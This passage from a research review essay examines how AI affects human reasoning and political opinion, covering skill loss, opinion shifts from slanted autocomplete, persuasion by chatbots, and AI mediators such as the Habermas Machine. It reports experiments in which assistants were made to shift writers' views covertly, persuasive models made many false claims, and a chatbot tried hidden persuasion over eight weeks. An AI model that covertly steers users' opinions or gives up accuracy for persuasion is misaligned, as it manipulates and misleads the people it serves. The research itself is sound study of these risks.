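The evidence linking less practice to lower skill is weaker. Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI, and their data on study time and on test results come from different groups of students. The skill estimate is based on fewer than 7,000 answers, and its plausible range is a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds.

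Adults can also learn less when AI does the work. In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), programmers learned an unfamiliar software library less well when they had access to AI. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a small experiment, with at most 35 participants, in which developers worked faster with an LLM but then took longer on tasks that required understanding the code, such as finding bugs. The developers generally knew that they understood the code less well. This awareness could prompt people to compensate, though people solving Shaw and Nave's puzzles were more confident when they had AI.

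People don't always perform worse without AI after using it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game in which they tried to end up with as many discs as possible. Players with AI finished with about 27 of 64 discs, against 22 for players without it. In later rounds without AI, the groups did not reliably differ. Players who had explained their reasoning most while using the AI did better in those rounds than people who had never had it, and the other AI users did no worse.

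*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports similar results from an experiment with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. But their later skill was more closely associated with how much they had continued to reason for themselves than with how often they had asked. Since people chose how much to reason, ability or motivation could also explain part of this association. Still, it suggests that how often a resident consults a chatbot reveals little about how her judgement is changing.

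*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) contains the test of unaided judgment closest to politics in subject matter. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news items about elections, protests and other topics were real or AI-generated. They discussed some items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by 21% while they were using it. By the fourth week, their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower than at the start.

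Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run, but they found no significant change over the month in the judgements participants made at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot. If participants had become worse judges of news, those scores should have fallen too, although a sample of 67 could hide a small decline. Talking to a persuasive chatbot may instead impair the judgements people make right afterwards. As *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out, the study also had no control group without AI, so boredom or harder items could account for the decline the researchers did find.

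Some of the most widely discussed studies are even weaker. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with an LLM, a search engine or no tools. They reported that the LLM group had weaker connectivity between brain regions and worse recall of the essays they had just written. The differences didn't fully disappear in a fourth session, when people who had used the LLM wrote without it.

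Only 18 people took part in that session. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the design needed about 159 participants, and they list inconsistencies in how the study reports its results. They argue that lower connectivity doesn't necessarily mean less thinking, and that failing to quote one's essay isn't the same as failing to understand it. People who let an LLM write sentences for them would naturally remember fewer of those sentences. The study is therefore weaker evidence that people's abilities declined than that they were less involved in writing the essays.

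Surveys can't establish a decline either. *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) linked AI use to weaker critical thinking, but a correlation doesn't show which causes which. People who already think less critically may turn to AI more. Shaw and Nave's first experiment gives some support to this explanation, since people who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often. In a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025), knowledge workers said they put less effort into critical thinking when they used AI. These reports don't measure skill, and people may sensibly spend less effort on a task that has become easier.

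Evidence from medicine is more worrying because it involves experienced professionals. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it did worse than they had before its introduction. But other changes at the clinics over the same period could also explain the decline.

The final step is that weaker ability leads to more reliance. To establish it, researchers would have to show that people whose unaided performance has dropped then choose to use AI more. Liu and colleagues predict a cycle in which each use of AI makes unaided effort feel harder and the next use more attractive. Their experiments ended before participants could choose whether to go back to the AI. The cycle could also stop by itself, for example if people notice they are getting worse and start to practise again.

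### Is AI just another calculator?

People have long given up skills that tools made unnecessary. Few adults do long division on paper, and hardly anyone thinks calculators have damaged their ability to reason. If chatbots are similar, a poor score on an unaided test proves little, since people will rarely have to work without a chatbot.

In an essay for Nautilus, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes between two kinds of tools. He calls an abacus a complementary cognitive artifact because expert users learn to picture it and can eventually calculate without it. He calls a calculator a competitive artifact because it makes people more capable while they have it, but when they lose it "we are no better than when we started". An essay published by the IEET, a think tank, suggests that this is because users can't see the calculator's method and so have no procedure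 to learn.

A chatbot can help people reason for themselves or do the reasoning for them. A resident who asks it to explain how engineers estimate flood risk may be able to read the next report without it. If she only asks whether the estimate is sound, she'll have to ask again next time. The chatbot's design also matters, since some chatbots offer hints before answers.

Krakauer claims only that people end up no better than when they started, which is milder than the claim that AI erodes their reasoning. Liu and colleagues' second experiment is consistent with this. People who had asked for answers did worse on the final problems than on the easy fractions at the beginning, while the control group did about as well on both. Since the final problems were mostly harder, practice may have helped the control group keep up, while the people who had asked for answers stayed at their original level.

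If so, the danger depends on how much practice a person already has at reasoning. A resident who has argued about planning for 30 years may lose little by asking a chatbot, at least at first. An 18-year-old who has never worked through a political question alone could fail to learn how. The school and college studies are mainly evidence of this second problem, which deserves attention because most of the young people in Gallup's survey had asked AI for advice.

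Liu and colleagues respond to the calculator objection by arguing that harder skills build on simpler ones. A pupil who can't handle fractions will struggle with algebra, even with a calculator. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that calculators and search engines left students to do the reasoning, whereas generative AI can do it for them. They add that the older tools caused no comparable decline in what students remember, but they can't test this with their data, which start in 2015, long after calculators became common.

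Chatbot users also need to catch mistakes, which calculator users rarely have to do because calculators almost never make them. In the first of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at rejecting a chatbot's mistakes. Using AI well seems to require some ability of one's own, though not necessarily the ability to do the whole task. Someone can sense that a flood estimate is far too low without being able to produce a better one.

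The comparison with calculators is weakest when the resident asks what the town should do. Everyone agrees on what makes a calculator's result correct, but the chatbot's answer depends on how it weighs rents, walks and flooding, so she can't look up whether it was right.

### From puzzles to political judgement

The Cognitive Reflection Test may not be a good measure of reflection. According to *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), several critics argue that much of the variation in people's scores comes from numerical or other cognitive ability. The test does predict some behaviour outside the laboratory; for example, people with lower scores tend to share more misinformation. But that is a difference between people, and it doesn't show that an AI that makes someone less reflective about the test's bat-and-ball problem will also make her less careful about an election.

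Surrender could be more or less common in politics than in these puzzles, because many residents already have a view on the forest, while people rarely have feelings about the price of a ball. Residents may look hard for mistakes when a chatbot disagrees with them and overlook its mistakes when it agrees. An average rate of checking would hide this difference. Researchers have tested how AI changes political opinions in separate experiments.

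Political incentives seem likely to make people surrender more of their reasoning to AI. Shaw and Nave's participants became more careful when they earned money for correct answers and learned of their mistakes immediately. A single vote almost never decides an election, and a housing policy's failure may take ten years to show and have several possible causes. Politics therefore looks more like the conditions in which participants accepted about four in five of the wrong answers they consulted. It also resembles Liu and colleagues' experiments, where nobody lost money by skipping a problem.

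Deliberation, however, involves other people, and all of these experiments left them out. A resident who expects her neighbour to ask how she knows that Mill Road will flood has a reason to check the chatbot's answer before the meeting. Shaw and Nave say that personal accountability might affect surrender, but they didn't test it. If accountability reduces surrender, public discussion would protect people's judgement, and those most at risk would be people who form opinions with a chatbot and never have to defend them.

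The results on effort probably carry over to politics best. Reading a long report or an opponent's argument takes patience whatever the subject, and the reading experiment found that people gave up more often after using AI. The results on accuracy carry over to factual political questions, such as whether a flood estimate is credible. None of the tests required people to weigh values or listen to others, so the results carry over least to those abilities. To find out whether AI weakens them, researchers would have to let some residents use it for months of local politics while a comparison group went without, then have both groups argue about the forest without AI.

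## Whose opinion is it when AI helps to form or write it?

A resident can reason as well as ever and still end up with an opinion about the forest that isn't really hers. This could happen if software keeps suggesting her next sentence as she writes, or if a chatbot argues her out of her view. Many experiments on this question used political topics, unlike most research on AI and skill. But they measured what individuals wrote and believed, and none of them had people deliberate with each other.

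### Writing with suggestions

In classic theories of writing, a writer asks herself what she thinks, recalls experiences and arguments, and then looks for the words. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reactive Writers* that when an assistant completes her sentences, the writer stops searching her memory for ideas and starts judging and extending the ideas it suggests. They call this reactive writing.

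The researchers asked 19 people to write a post, with an AI assistant, about whether social media is good for society. The assistant offered text whenever someone stopped typing for about two seconds. The researchers had prompted it to take either a positive or a critical view, without telling the writers. Right afterwards, they replayed each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment with the same task, in which 462 people wrote without AI.

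The interviews suggest that reactive writing has three steps. A suggestion first captures the writer's attention, often in the middle of a thought. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant complained. The writer then decides whether to keep it, usually based on whether she agrees with it. Often, it was enough that the writer didn't disagree. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Finally, the writer adapts the text by rewording it or adding a personal experience, which tends to leave the AI's main point in place. Even a rejected suggestion could set the topic, because some people wrote a rebuttal to it.

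Most writers felt in control because they could delete anything they disliked. They could reject any sentence, but they didn't choose which ideas the assistant offered. A resident who meant to write about flooding might see a fluent sentence about property values, agree with it, add a story about her own street, and never write about the flooding.

In the logs, about 31% of writers' text came from the assistant on average, but they finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in her essay were about four times as high, and the odds that she wrote about it in her own words were 65% higher.

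These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it based its suggestions on what people had already typed. Someone who had started a sentence about bullying was likely to see more about bullying. Comparing the groups gives better evidence of influence, since the experimenters decided who got which assistant. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people without AI, while people with the positive one wrote more about global connections. Each AI group also covered a narrower range of topics than the group without AI. Some of that narrowing resulted from the experiment's design, since each assistant pushed one side. Bhat and colleagues caution that their strongest conclusions apply to opinionated assistants.

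### Changing the writer's mind

The logs came from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 participants wrote about social media and then answered a survey about it. The assistant's slant affected the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in the survey. Most participants did not notice the assistant's bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

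*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an AI assistant that favoured testing, some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and some had no AI. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with no AI, and more than the list did, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift.

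Roughly 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. This is surprising, because people who reject every suggestion are probably more likely than others to disagree with them. The assistant's suggestions may therefore shift a resident's opinion even if she types every word of her letter herself.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift. About three-quarters of those who received AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*,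 and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

This is good evidence that a slanted assistant can change people's stated opinions without their noticing, but it is less clear why. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or have the AI's points freshest in mind. If the last explanation is right, the effect could fade within days, and the experiments measured only short-term changes. The researchers also made the assistants biased on purpose, so everyday autocomplete probably shifts opinions less on any one issue. All three studies come from overlapping teams, so independent replication would be valuable.

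Mor Naaman, a co-author of all three papers, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. With that habit, people would again search their memory before turning to AI, but these experiments did not test it.

### What readers infer about the writer

In a deliberation, people also learn from a letter who is speaking, how sure she is and whether she might compromise. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested how AI assistance affects those signals. In their main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with each of three political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about it. An AI model then produced another paragraph from the rating, the list or the writer's own text, and the writer edited it until it reflected her opinion. About 10,000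 other people, who were not told about the AI, read the paragraphs and judged the writers on 29 attributes.

When the same people used AI, they came across differently on all 29 measures. On 100-point scales, they seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident, and their paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative. They also seemed more optimistic and less angry. The odds of readers placing them in a higher bracket rose about fivefold for education and about fourfold for income. The distortions were smaller when the AI had the writer's full paragraph to work from, but they persisted even when it was told only to "improve" the paragraph.

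Röttger and colleagues use "distortion" for a difference between readers' impressions of two texts from the same person. They don't compare those impressions with the truth about the writer. When the impressions differ, at least one must be wrong, but it isn't always the one from the AI version. Someone with a clear view who struggles to write may be easier to understand with AI's help. Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own 63% of the time, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

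Writers' preference for the AI text is still poor evidence that it was faithful to what they thought. Most said they wouldn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme, yet they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually lightly. In a follow-up study, some writers had to acknowledge a notice that AI tends to have this effect, but they did not reliably edit more or choose the AI text less often. Röttger and colleagues concede that people might take more care with a letter to their own council than with a paragraph in a paid online study.

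They also tried to fix the problem in the model. Instructing it to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference. They then generated several drafts, predicted how extreme each would seem to readers, and picked the one closest to the writer's own position. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI text also fell, from 58.9% to 48.8%. Writers had liked how the earlier AI drafts made them seem more confident and clearer, and the selected drafts did this less. A company that competes for users therefore has little reason to offer the more faithful assistant.

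AI also made writers seem more alike. On 22 of the 29 attributes, impressions varied less across the AI paragraphs than across the ones people wrote alone. Writers who had seemed among the least confident gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed very confident gained fewer than three. A council reading letters about the forest could therefore struggle to tell which residents have firm views and which are nearly undecided. The study provides only weak evidence that AI also makes people seem closed to persuasion, since their apparent openness to changing their minds fell by less than one point.

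These impressions affected readers' behaviour. In one experiment, readers divided 20 pence between themselves and a paragraph's author, whose share was tripled and who could return some of it. Readers gave AI-assisted authors about 1.6 pence more than unassisted ones. In another experiment, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than unassisted ones. This advantage rose to 2.9 points where AI had changed impressions of the writer a lot, and there was no significant advantage where it had changed them little. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortions themselves probably matter. But AI changed impressions most when the original writing was weak, so part of the advantage may just come from the better writing.

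### Arguing with a chatbot

A chatbot can also change someone's opinion openly, by arguing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and most discussed a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in the average condition, moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. In a follow-up with one model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

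Offering facts and evidence was the most successful strategy. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than one point. These results suggest that AI persuasion works more like ordinary argument than a psychological trick.

But many of the models' claims were wrong. Across all the conversations, 81% were rated accurate, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to focus on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. In those conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were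 inaccurate. A resident discussing the forest with such a system would hear six or seven false claims and about 15 true ones.

False claims don't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. So an honest chatbot could in principle be just as persuasive, although a company that trained its model only for persuasion might not notice it becoming less honest.

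The quantity of information also seems to explain why AI can be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and stood to win cash prizes. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received further coaching. A resident chatting with an AI may face a dozen new points before she has thought about the first, whereas at a public meeting she can ask a neighbour to slow down and defend one point before making the next.

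All these participants were paid to have a political argument, which few people do with a chatbot in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people while they use it for other things. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

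Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, that is about one percentage point versus 21. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the hidden-persuasion group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

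The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately. If it faded as much in a month as the effects did in the 2025 experiments, about 0.14 would remain, still four times the effect of hidden persuasion. A company might persuade people more effectively by training a model to do so instead of just changing its instructions, and participants knew they were in a study. Even so, this is the best evidence so far on everyday use, and it suggests secret steering on a single issue is a smaller danger than the earlier experiments implied. It is less reassuring about a resident who asks a chatbot what to think about the forest, because she starts the political conversation herself.

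Warnings seem to help in such conversations, although they failed in the co-writing experiment. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two studies, one of them about building denser housing, the warning cut the change in people's opinions by about half. Telling people which side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection.

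The difference may arise because a warned person can discount what a chatbot tells her, while someone who writes with suggestions has helped to build the argument and has nobody to discount. But this is a guess, because the experiments also differed in their topics and models. Halving persuasion may not always be good, either. A warned resident might dismiss a sound flood estimate along with a misleading one, and Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning instead of just more sceptical.

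### When is persuasion learning?

People whom an AI has persuaded often describe the experience as learning. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations with AI about conspiracy theories, participants whose belief had weakened overwhelmingly credited the AI's facts, evidence and logic, while far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. If the facts were true and relevant, someone who gave up a false belief because of them has gained agency, since she can now act on more accurate beliefs. But people's own explanations are limited evidence, because most participants in the co-writing experiments wrongly thought they knew what had influenced them.

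The experiment on basic income gives a reason for doubt. In the open conversations, the chatbot argued against whatever view the person already held. It moved supporters 0.42 standard deviations against the policy and opponents 0.22 towards it. Both groups were judging the same policy, so the direction in which they moved depended on the chatbot's instructions, not on the policy's merits. People in either group could reasonably have changed their minds, and they may have learned something true, but neither group had heard enough to settle the question. A resident who asks a chatbot for advice may not realise that she has heard only one side.

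Neighbours also argue one-sidedly, but the resident knows which one wants cheaper rent and which one walks a dog in the forest, and she can hear them answer each other. With a chatbot, she has to ask for the other side, and she can't see the chatbot's instructions. AI persuasion is therefore closest to ordinary learning when the chatbot's claims are accurate, it discloses any aim to persuade, and the listener has a real chance to hear the best reply.

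Those conditions concern the conversation. To test separately whether the resident has made the new opinion her own, researchers could return a week or two later and talk to her without AI. They could first ask her to restate her reasons and give the best reason on the other side. Next, they could raise an objection the chatbot never mentioned and see whether she can defend her view, or at least recognise that the objection matters. Finally, they could give her a real correction to one of the facts she relied on and see whether she revises her view or becomes less confident in it.

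Restating is the easiest part to pass for the wrong reason. Reactive writers readily added their own experiences to points the AI had chosen, so a fluent explanation may show only that someone has elaborated on the AI's suggestion. Defending has a similar weakness, because clever people can find arguments for almost anything they already believe. Revising is a better test. If the resident opposes clearing the forest because of a flood estimate, and the estimate turns out to be ten times too high, her view should weaken unless she has other reasons. If nothing could change her view, it probably doesn't rest on the reasons she gives.

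Many people would fail these tests on opinions they formed without AI, from their parents, their party or a newspaper. A fair study would therefore compare people who had discussed the issue with a chatbot to people who had read about it or talked to a neighbour. If all the groups did equally badly, AI would not be the cause. Effort may matter more than prior knowledge. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used questions about physics, logic and probability, and found that a willingness to think carefully seemed to protect people from an AI's bad arguments better than expertise did. It would therefore be worth testing residents who know nothing about hydrology but like to question what they hear.

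Someone could also pass all three tests and still be misled. She might defend her view well with false figures, so researchers would also have to check her facts. She might also not notice that she had dropped one of her original concerns. To catch that, researchers could ask her to list what matters to her about the forest before she opens the chatbot, then show her the list after she has written her letter. If flooding was at the top and the letter doesn't mention it, she can say whether she changed her mind or forgot.

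## Does an AI mediator help a group reason, or only agree on wording?

An AI mediator has to write for several people who disagree, whereas a letter to the council represents only one resident. If the renter, the dog walker and the ecologist all approve the same paragraph about the forest, they may have worked out how their concerns fit together, or the paragraph may be so vague that each of them can read their own view into it.

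The best-known evidence comes from experiments on Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Participants gave reasons for their views on real political questions and responded to a group statement, which is much closer to political deliberation than solving puzzles is. But they never spoke to each other, and no public decision depended on what they agreed on.

### How the Habermas Machine works

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) call their system a "caucus mediator", after human mediators who meet each party to a dispute privately before proposing a settlement. Suppose five residents use it to discuss whether the town should clear the forest. Each spends five minutes writing an opinion and the reasons for it, without showing the others. In the experiments, these opinions averaged 65 words.

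An LLM trained on group statements that earlier participants rated highly then drafts 16 candidate statements from the five opinions. A second, smaller model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each resident would rank the drafts, given what that resident wrote. The system uses these predictions as ballots in a simulated election where every ballot counts equally. The voting rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

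The system repeats this process to produce a few winning statements, which the real residents rate and rank. They then criticize the top one in writing, again in private. The dog walker might complain that it ignores the footpaths. The system drafts new statements that take the critiques into account, and the residents rank those too. Finally, they choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one. The round takes about 15 minutes, and participants know that an algorithm writes the statements.

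The researchers also tested which parts of the system mattered. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say that the simulated election contributed most to the high approval. Much of the machine's success therefore comes from predicting which drafts people will accept.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues picked one member of each six-person group at random to mediate, gave them some training, and offered a generous bonus for the statements the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers accounted for length.

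The machine had a modest advantage over human mediators who weren't professionals and had no critique phase in the comparison. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority view.

Across three groups, participants preferred the statement revised after the critiques over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they simply preferred the later statement, the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements came from a machine that had not seen the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that took account of the critiques higher.

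Opinions on the issues also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority side adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch for every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

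Reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this effect, since agreement stayed the same when 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. But an exploratory analysis found a similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. Tessler and colleagues therefore suggest that the convergence may come from this kind of mediation rather than anything special about AI.

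The researchers measured whose views the statements reflected, using software that places a text on a scale from disagreeing to agreeing with a proposal. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. That weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques, so the statements did not reflect only the majority's views. Participants still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

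These weights describe a statement's position, not its reasons. A statement could move towards the dog walker's position without mentioning why she wants to keep the forest.

The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants met for an hour a week over three weeks, without the expert testimony that such assemblies normally include. Agreement rose again, and on five of the nine questions there was some evidence that opinions shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

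Tessler and colleagues found no significant sign that a slant in the machine's statements caused these shifts. But every group in the assembly used the machine, so the results can't show how the same people's views would have changed if they had talked to each other instead.

### Why people might approve of a statement

A statement may win high approval because it integrates people's views or because its wording is vague. In the first case, the residents might agree to build on a third of the forest if an independent engineer finds that Mill Road won't flood, and to record that they still disagree about the rest. In the second, the statement might say that the town should meet its housing needs while protecting the green spaces people value. Almost anyone could sign that, but the council couldn't tell from it whether to clear any of the forest.

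Vague statements have an advantage in any system that rewards approval. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, observes that people with different views agree more easily on abstract or inoffensive statements than on concrete ones. That work used a different tool, but the Habermas Machine also selects for approval.

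Some results suggest that the mediator integrated participants' views instead of only finding wording they could accept. Outside raters found the statements informative, and the critiques improved them. Participants also changed their answers to a separate question about the issue itself, which a vague paragraph would give them little reason to do. People who saw more statements leaning towards the majority were not more likely to join it, which is some evidence that participants did not change their answers just to fit in with the group.

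Vague wording could explain other results at least as well. Participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text in 66.6% of rounds, yet they reported no change of view in 60.3%. So in at least a quarter of rounds, a participant's view stayed the same but the group statement still seemed to express it better. The AI mediator may have expressed that view more clearly, or its wording may have been broad enough to cover it. The measure of minority influence doesn't rule out vague wording, because a vague statement would also fall between the two sides.

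People may also approve of a statement because of who they think wrote it. In a letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised concerns about the machine's perceived objectivity. According to MINT's short summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that people's trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method and the training. A resident who thinks the machine has calculated the group's true opinion may examine its statement less carefully than one a neighbour wrote. Participants knew an algorithm was involved, so the experiments can't rule out this effect.

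### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could learn more by testing what people think they have agreed to. They would recruit groups that disagree about the forest and randomly assign them to different kinds of mediation. Some groups would use the Habermas Machine as it is, some would use a version that must write concrete statements and name any remaining disagreement, and some would get deliberately vague statements of the same length. A comparison group would talk without AI.

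After rating the final statement, each participant would privately say whether it supports, rules out or leaves open each of several specific plans, such as putting 80 homes on the eastern edge of the forest. If the renter thinks the statement supports that plan and the dog walker thinks it rules the plan out, they have agreed only on wording. If both say it leaves the plan open, the statement is vague, but they both know that it is. The researchers would need to ask about the same plans beforehand, since people who already agreed would probably read the statement the same way.

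Outside raters should also score how specific each statement is, without knowing how popular it was. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, includes a scoring guide for this. Its example of a statement that may win high support but deserves a low quality score is "the wage should be fair."

A concrete statement could still come from the machine's reasoning rather than the residents'. Each participant would write the best case for a position she rejects, and people who hold that position would grade it to test her own understanding. A week later, the groups would discuss a related question, such as building on the rail yard, without AI. The Deliberative Reason Index could show whether their reasoning had become more consistent.

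The researchers could test Cohen and Kugelberg's concern by telling half the groups that a person had written the statement. If those groups approved of the same statement less than the others did, part of the machine's advantage would come from its reputation for neutrality.

Integration would be the better explanation if members of the AI-mediated groups interpreted their group's statement the same way and described opposing views more accurately than before. If the deliberately vague statements won just as much approval, and people in both conditions interpreted their statements differently from one another, approval would be poor evidence of shared reasoning.

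### What approval leaves out

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the philosophy of technology, makes a related objection in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He accepts the statistical findings but points out that the researchers didn't measure trust, mutual respect or empathy, or whether participants understood their opponents better. He argues that without these measures, nobody can tell whether the machine encourages democratic engagement or only finds a compromise in wording. He also thinks friction between people is valuable, because disagreement and emotion help them see what others care about.

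The closest evidence comes from surveys taken after each discussion. Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, usually felt they had influenced the outcome, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is mildly reassuring, but people can feel well informed about the other side and still describe it badly. The published results also don't show how well participants reasoned later without the AI mediator.

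In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three divide real money among charities. Each group talked for five minutes per round. In the larger of the two studies, an LLM facilitated some rounds but not others. The facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but people preferred having it, most often because they found it more inclusive. Neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation.

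The facilitators also shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions. Parisi and colleagues studied brief decisions about donations, not political deliberation, and every group already had a reason to agree because greater consensus gave it more influence over the final payout. Still, their results show that people can find a process more inclusive even when its measured equality hasn't improved and the AI is influencing the result.

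AI has had better results when it prepares people to talk to each other. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans on three political issues, including work requirements for Medicaid. Some participants first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and a third group watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed the issue in group chats of three, without the chatbot.

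Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher on discussion quality, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video and 0.27 compared with written reflection. The criteria included how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. After the chatbot session, participants also reported more empathy for people on the other side and a better understanding of their reasoning.

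This study measured political discussion itself, and it tested people after the AI coaching ended, though only a few minutes later. Its main weakness is that the same LLM coached the participants and scored their discussions, so the scores might favour habits it had taught. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's and had people check a sample of 108 messages, which reduces this concern. The findings on empathy and understanding also rely on participants' own reports.

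Private conversations with AI don't always make people more open. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compares an AI that prepared people for a negotiation with human mediators who did the same. Affirmation appeared in 36.6% of the AI's messages and 18.9% of the human mediators' messages. After talking to the AI, people rated the disputed issues as slightly more important to them on average, while those who talked to a human mediator rated them as less important. The researchers suspected that too much affirmation was hardening people's positions, so they instructed the AI to challenge people more.

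In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who debated an AI from the opposing side of a political issue understood that side's perspective less well in the moment than people who wrote an essay for it without AI. The difference was 0.53 standard deviations, larger than the benefit Li and colleagues found for discussion quality. Together, this study and the one on negotiation show that researchers can measure understanding and flexibility and that AI can make both worse, but neither study tested an AI that drafts group statements.

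### Is agreement the right goal?

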